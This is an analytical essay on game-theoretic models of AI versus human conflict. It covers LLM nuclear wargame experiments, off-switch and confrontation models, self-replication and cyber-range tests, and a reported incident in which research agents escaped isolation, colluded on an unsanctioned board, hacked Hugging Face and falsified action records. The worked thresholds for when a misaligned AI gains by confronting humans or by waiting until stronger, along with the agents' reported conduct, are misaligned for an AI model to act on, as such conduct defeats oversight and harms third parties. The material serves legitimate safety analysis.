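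They also tested giving the players more moves before they choose. Adding a trusted mediator who makes private recommendations raised the share of jointly best choices by up to 31 percentage points. Unlike the wall in the village example, messages and binding contracts made the result worse in the game of chicken. Mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

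### Order, wording and free answers

Cobben and colleagues also showed that the order of a list can affect how often models coordinate. In their games, two players who cannot communicate do well only if they choose the same option. Models did so about 85 per cent of the time when both saw the options in the same order. When the order was random, their success rate fell by 10.5 points. The first item on the list had served as a focal point, an option that each player picks because it expects the other to find it obvious. Two governments in a crisis do not share a printed list, so this part of the models' success came from the experiment's design.

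Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run, so a preference for the first option does not distort their averages. All five runs of a prompt gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. This can be consistent with a strong preference, because a model that chose one option 84 per cent of the time would choose it in all five runs only about 42 per cent of the time. Still, a single run is weak evidence of what a model tends to do.

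The experimenters also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often, although those options were already on the list. Because the sentences were added together, the experiment can't show whether the threat to survival or the reminder of the nuclear option caused the increase.

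Touchent kept the moves and payoffs fixed and changed the language. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. With the English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

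Without a list, the researcher has to interpret whatever the model writes. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked for free-text answers and measured how much their meanings differed. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. Some of the recommendations had almost nothing in common. A fixed list would have hidden some of this variety by putting different plans under the same heading. But their measure doesn't distinguish more aggressive plans from less aggressive ones, so we can't tell from this experiment whether lists make models more warlike.

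### Do the models think it is only a story?

Language models are trained on many war novels and Cold War strategy books. A model may therefore recognise an invented crisis as fiction and continue it as a dramatic story, and its choices would then be weak evidence of what it would advise in a real crisis.

Researchers have tried several ways to address the concern that models may act differently when they know a crisis is simulated. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the reasoning of ten models for signs that they knew they were being tested and had changed their behaviour to pass. It found such signs in 0.34 per cent of samples on average. This is useful evidence, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

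Payne also responds to the related criticism that the Cold War details he included steered the models. He argues that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the three behaved very differently with identical instructions. This shows that the instructions did not fully determine the play, but they could still explain behaviour that all three models shared, such as never conceding.

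Touchent's experience supports the objection. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. All nine models then took part, and refusal practically disappeared as an available move. Cobben and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs. Models had cooperated in nearly half of cases with the story, but without it they chose the selfish equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time. Models evidently respond to whether a choice looks like a game, so it is risky to extend results from labelled games to real decisions.

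### A model playing a state is not playing itself

Salib and Goldstein model the AI system as a player with its own goals, whereas in these experiments it plays or advises a state whose situation the researcher has written. Payne's instructions also supplied personalities, describing one state's leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini wrote in that role that its unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it may have been expressing its own strategy or playing the part well.

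The results show that some current models will choose nuclear strikes when a prompt gives them a suitable role and reason. GPT-5.2's behavior changed under deadlines, which suggests that a model's restraint under one set of conditions is poor evidence of restraint under another. Both findings matter for anyone who plans to use a model as a military adviser, because it would also work from a role and a set of options that other people had written.

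The experiments are much less informative about which moves an AI system would find for itself. A player in Payne's game could not cut the other side's communications, bribe a general or copy itself to another computer, because those actions were not on the ladder. Jensen and colleagues counted any answer that was neither a listed option nor a stated refusal as a failure, so they would have put a clever sixth option in the same category as a response that ran out of space. To learn what moves an AI system could add, researchers need evidence from settings without a list, including cases in which AI systems acted outside an assigned task.

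## The evidence on what an AI system and its human opponents could do

Evidence of this kind is recent, so theorists who model an AI system resisting its owners have usually had to assume what it can do. Two such models assume that resistance always works.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human who can switch off a robot that is considering an action. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain whether the human would like the action.

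Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows which case is true, waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 on average, because the human stops the harmful action and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an unsure robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it gains whenever the action could be either good or bad.

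Real people make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability *k*, waiting has an expected value of 10*k* − 3, so the robot defers only if *k* is above 0.7. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

Bypassing the human always works in this game and doesn't reduce the robot's payoff. If it worked only half the time, and the human otherwise switched the robot off first, bypassing would be worth 2 instead of 4. The robot would then defer to anyone who was right more than half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work the case where disabling the switch lowers the robot's payoff, along with further options for the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their results to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, but the robot's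 ability to bypass the human remained an assumption.

### When confrontation cannot fail

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers a misaligned AI system, which doesn't care what the humans want. The system earns 1 unit of reward in each step that it keeps running, and it values a unit in the next step at 0.99 of a unit now. In each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the humans shut it down permanently. It can instead "confront" them, which permanently ends their control. Saklakov assumes that confrontation succeeds, to keep the analysis simple.

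A system that complies multiplies each later reward by 0.99 for impatience and by 0.99 for the chance of surviving, so compliance is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. A system that confronts loses the first step's reward but keeps all the later ones, which are worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99 before subtracting the cost of confrontation. It therefore confronts if that cost is below about 48.75. A less patient system that values the next step at 0.9 and faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown at each step would confront only if the cost were below about 3.74.

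Saklakov mentions that strong controls could make success unlikely, but he doesn't work out that case. The following extension is not in his paper. Suppose confrontation succeeds with probability *s*, is worth nothing if it fails, and reduces the system's payoff by *C* either way. The system then gains from confrontation only if 99*s* − *C* is more than 50.25. It needs a chance of success above about 0.51 if *C* is 0, and above about 0.61 if *C* is 10.

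The thresholds change if nobody notices a failed attempt and the system carries on as before, having lost one step's reward.

| If confrontation fails | Chance of success needed at zero cost | Chance of success needed at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The humans shut the system down | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Nobody notices | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Humans who reliably catch failed attempts can deter a system that would succeed half the time. If the humans miss failures, a free attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above about 2 per cent.

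A compliant system may also be waiting to grow stronger before it confronts humans. Saklakov shows that the system in his model should confront immediately or never, but he accepts that this would change if it could grow stronger. Suppose its chance of success is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 after 20 steps, with no cost and with shutdown after a failure. Confronting now is worth 49.5 and complying forever 50.25, but complying for 20 steps and then confronting is worth about 76. For those 20 steps, it behaves exactly like a system that will never confront anyone. The humans then face an opponent that is growing stronger, as Germany did with Russia before 1914.

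Saklakov next lets the humans choose between trusting the system and shutting it down first. He concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the system loses nothing by confronting them. That conclusion depends on the 1 per cent shutdown risk remaining even when the humans trust the system. If trust removes the risk, compliance is worth 100, which is more than a certain takeover with no losses, and peace is an equilibrium. Peace is still an equilibrium if the risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per step when the system loses nothing by confrontation, or below about 1 in 800 when it loses 10. Humans might struggle to make a promise of such low risk credible, since an owner has the legal right to shut a system down.

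### Ability, access and resources

Before listing a move such as "copy itself to another computer" for an AI system, an analyst needs to establish three things: whether the system is able to carry out the steps, whether it has access to the necessary files and networks, and whether it has the resources, such as money and enough computing power to run the copy. A laboratory test of skill mainly provides evidence about ability, and a developer can change the system's access within hours.

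METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a similar division. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts evidence about agents inside AI companies into means, motive and opportunity. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) Means are the harmful actions agents could take, opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards, and motive belongs with payoffs. In its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR judged it plausible that these agents could have launched a "rogue deployment" of a minimal kind and had a motive for doing so. In a rogue deployment, agents operate without people knowing about it or having allowed it.

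The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the steps of self-replication separately. Its *RepliBench* (2025) contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on a new computer and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The models could rent computers from cloud companies but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave a success rate of 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

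These were controlled tests of separate steps. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but this is useful only if the failed attempts don't raise an alarm. A system with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four steps completes all four only 41 per cent of the time.

The institute tests longer sequences on cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks built for practising attacks. One range represents a company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, and models were not penalised for setting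 off alarms.

A newer result concerns attacks that nobody asked the model to make. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were again fully simulated.

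### What a failed test leaves open

Before April 2026 there were several reasons to include "take over a company network" in the AI system's list of moves, though an analyst looking at the 32-step range might have left it off.

If a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of a 32-step task, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task only 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 72 per cent of the time. A small improvement in skill can thus turn a move that usually fails into one that usually works. Small samples also mislead, since a model with a one-in-four chance of success will fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

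The result also depends on how hard the testers try. When the institute allowed ten times as much computing, performance on its ranges improved by up to 59 per cent. Better tools can have a similar effect. A model may also refuse a task that it could do, or deliberately do badly if it detects a test. Sometimes a model fails because the task has no solution.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even an AI system far more intelligent than people would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. These limits are firmer than any test result, so an analyst can safely delete a move that breaks them. For any other move, it seems better to record the test result as a probability, with the date and conditions, than to delete the move.

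### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked under reduced safeguards, and the company's controls were supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents communicated through unapproved channels, reached the internet, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company did not intend to release.

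Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

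The agents were looking for a way to get a passing score, a much narrower aim than escaping human control. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR found that the break-in to another company's systems seemed mainly intended to reveal how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version made no such check and most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted.

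Neither theoretical model includes a move like this. The robot in the off-switch game either defers to the human or bypasses the human, and Saklakov's system either complies or takes control permanently. The real agents asked one another for help, divided up the work, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The main victim was a third party, which neither model includes as a player.

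Tests of single agents would have missed much of this, because the group reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone. Some agents waited when another asked them to hold off, but others ignored requests to pause and got in the way, so the group was not quite a single player. Salib and Goldstein think identical copies could form a single decision-maker. These agents had different tasks but shared an obstacle, and they partly acted as one without prior agreement.

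METR's investigators warn that their data lacks some of the agents' communication, and that they had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The incident is good evidence of what these models could do in a test with reduced safeguards, but weaker evidence about the public versions, which have more safeguards and different access.

OpenAI's available moves also differed from what a list on paper would suggest. It could have stopped the tests at any time, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. One internal team had seen some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, so they were partly unaware of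 stopping the agents as an available move. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI started stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert, and connected its agents to the attack the next day. Until the alert, the second row of the thresholds table described the situation better than the first. OpenAI also isolated the main model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

### Options against a system that has spread

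OpenAI could stop these agents because they ran on its computers. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at RAND, asks in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* what the United States could do about a system that had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose three options that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

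| Option | Main doubts about whether it would work | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics | Strong effects cover a small area, and buildings shield equipment | Loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | There is no central switch, and the AI system might find other routes | Disruption of finance, public safety, infrastructure and military systems |
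| Releasing specialised AI tools to crowd out or hunt the system | The tools are speculative, and the rogue system might defeat them | People might lose control of the tools too |

The first option, like the missile silos, shows the difference between a move and a result. The United States can set off nuclear weapons in space, but it can't be sure that doing so would disable an AI system. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. A metal-sided building without windows would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. He thinks nobody could know the full effect without trying it. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike unless the United States had convinced them otherwise.

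One way to shut down the internet would be to disable its naming system. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's top-level servers have headquarters in the United States, which might make this easier. But people need names such as "rand.org" more than software does, and a capable AI system could use numerical addresses instead. Physical disconnection would involve over 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

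Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options. One kind would use up computing power that the rogue system needs, and another would find and delete the system. The second kind could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. But a tool restricted enough for people to control might be too weak to win. He suggests using the options in layers, with tools first, an internet shutdown next and nuclear explosions as a last resort. The order matters because each step can rule out earlier moves. A tool that spreads through networks can't go far after a shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse might destroy the data centres it runs on.

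Vermeer concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable. This conclusion applies to a very late stage of a crisis, because he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI system. He expects local measures to be better wherever people can identify specific targets. The options he considers are therefore a poor guide to what humans could do in the first week, when the AI system may still be in a few known places.

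### Officials with an unexplained attack

Vermeer also worked on a RAND exercise about that earlier stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the others were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

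The participants' preferred moves depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, including over Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't easily do both. Some moves made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

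Uncertainty about the culprit can make an available move not worth using. In an invented example, a rogue AI system would cause 100 units of harm, and a shutdown would do 10 units of damage and have a one-in-five chance of stopping the system. Officials who are sure that an AI system is responsible expect a shutdown to prevent 20 units of harm, which is more than the damage it would do, so they order it. If they think there is only a 30 per cent chance that an AI system is responsible, they expect to prevent 6 units, so they wait. This example shows why participants in all four sessions wanted the government to become better at identifying attackers quickly.

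Participants also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of vehicles, robots and other networked machines. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. In the second round, they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, the option that Vermeer later found unattractive. In one session, participants pointed out that the AI system would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a shutdown or counterattack.

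The exercise was better at finding moves missing from the list of human options than at testing the moves already on it. RAND had written both rounds in advance, so nothing the participants recommended in the first round could stop the AI agents from spreading in the second. A version in which isolating data centres early sometimes worked would give better evidence about the value of that move.

### Pausing training

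A developer can also stop training its own models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported in late August that OpenAI had slowed its most advanced work while it improved its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

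The August pause covered only some training, but OpenAI's September pause also covered testing and some uses of finished models. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents during the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. The August pause had a fixed length, whereas in September OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

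On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

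A developer's pause has the best evidence of the human moves considered here, because companies have already paused, at some commercial cost. A pause doesn't stop a copy running on someone else's computers, and the incident of 20 September suggests that the August measures had not fixed the underlying problem. One company also can't pause another's work, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. A game in which a single player called "humans" can choose to pause AI development therefore assumes an agreement among companies and governments that the September accord does not provide.
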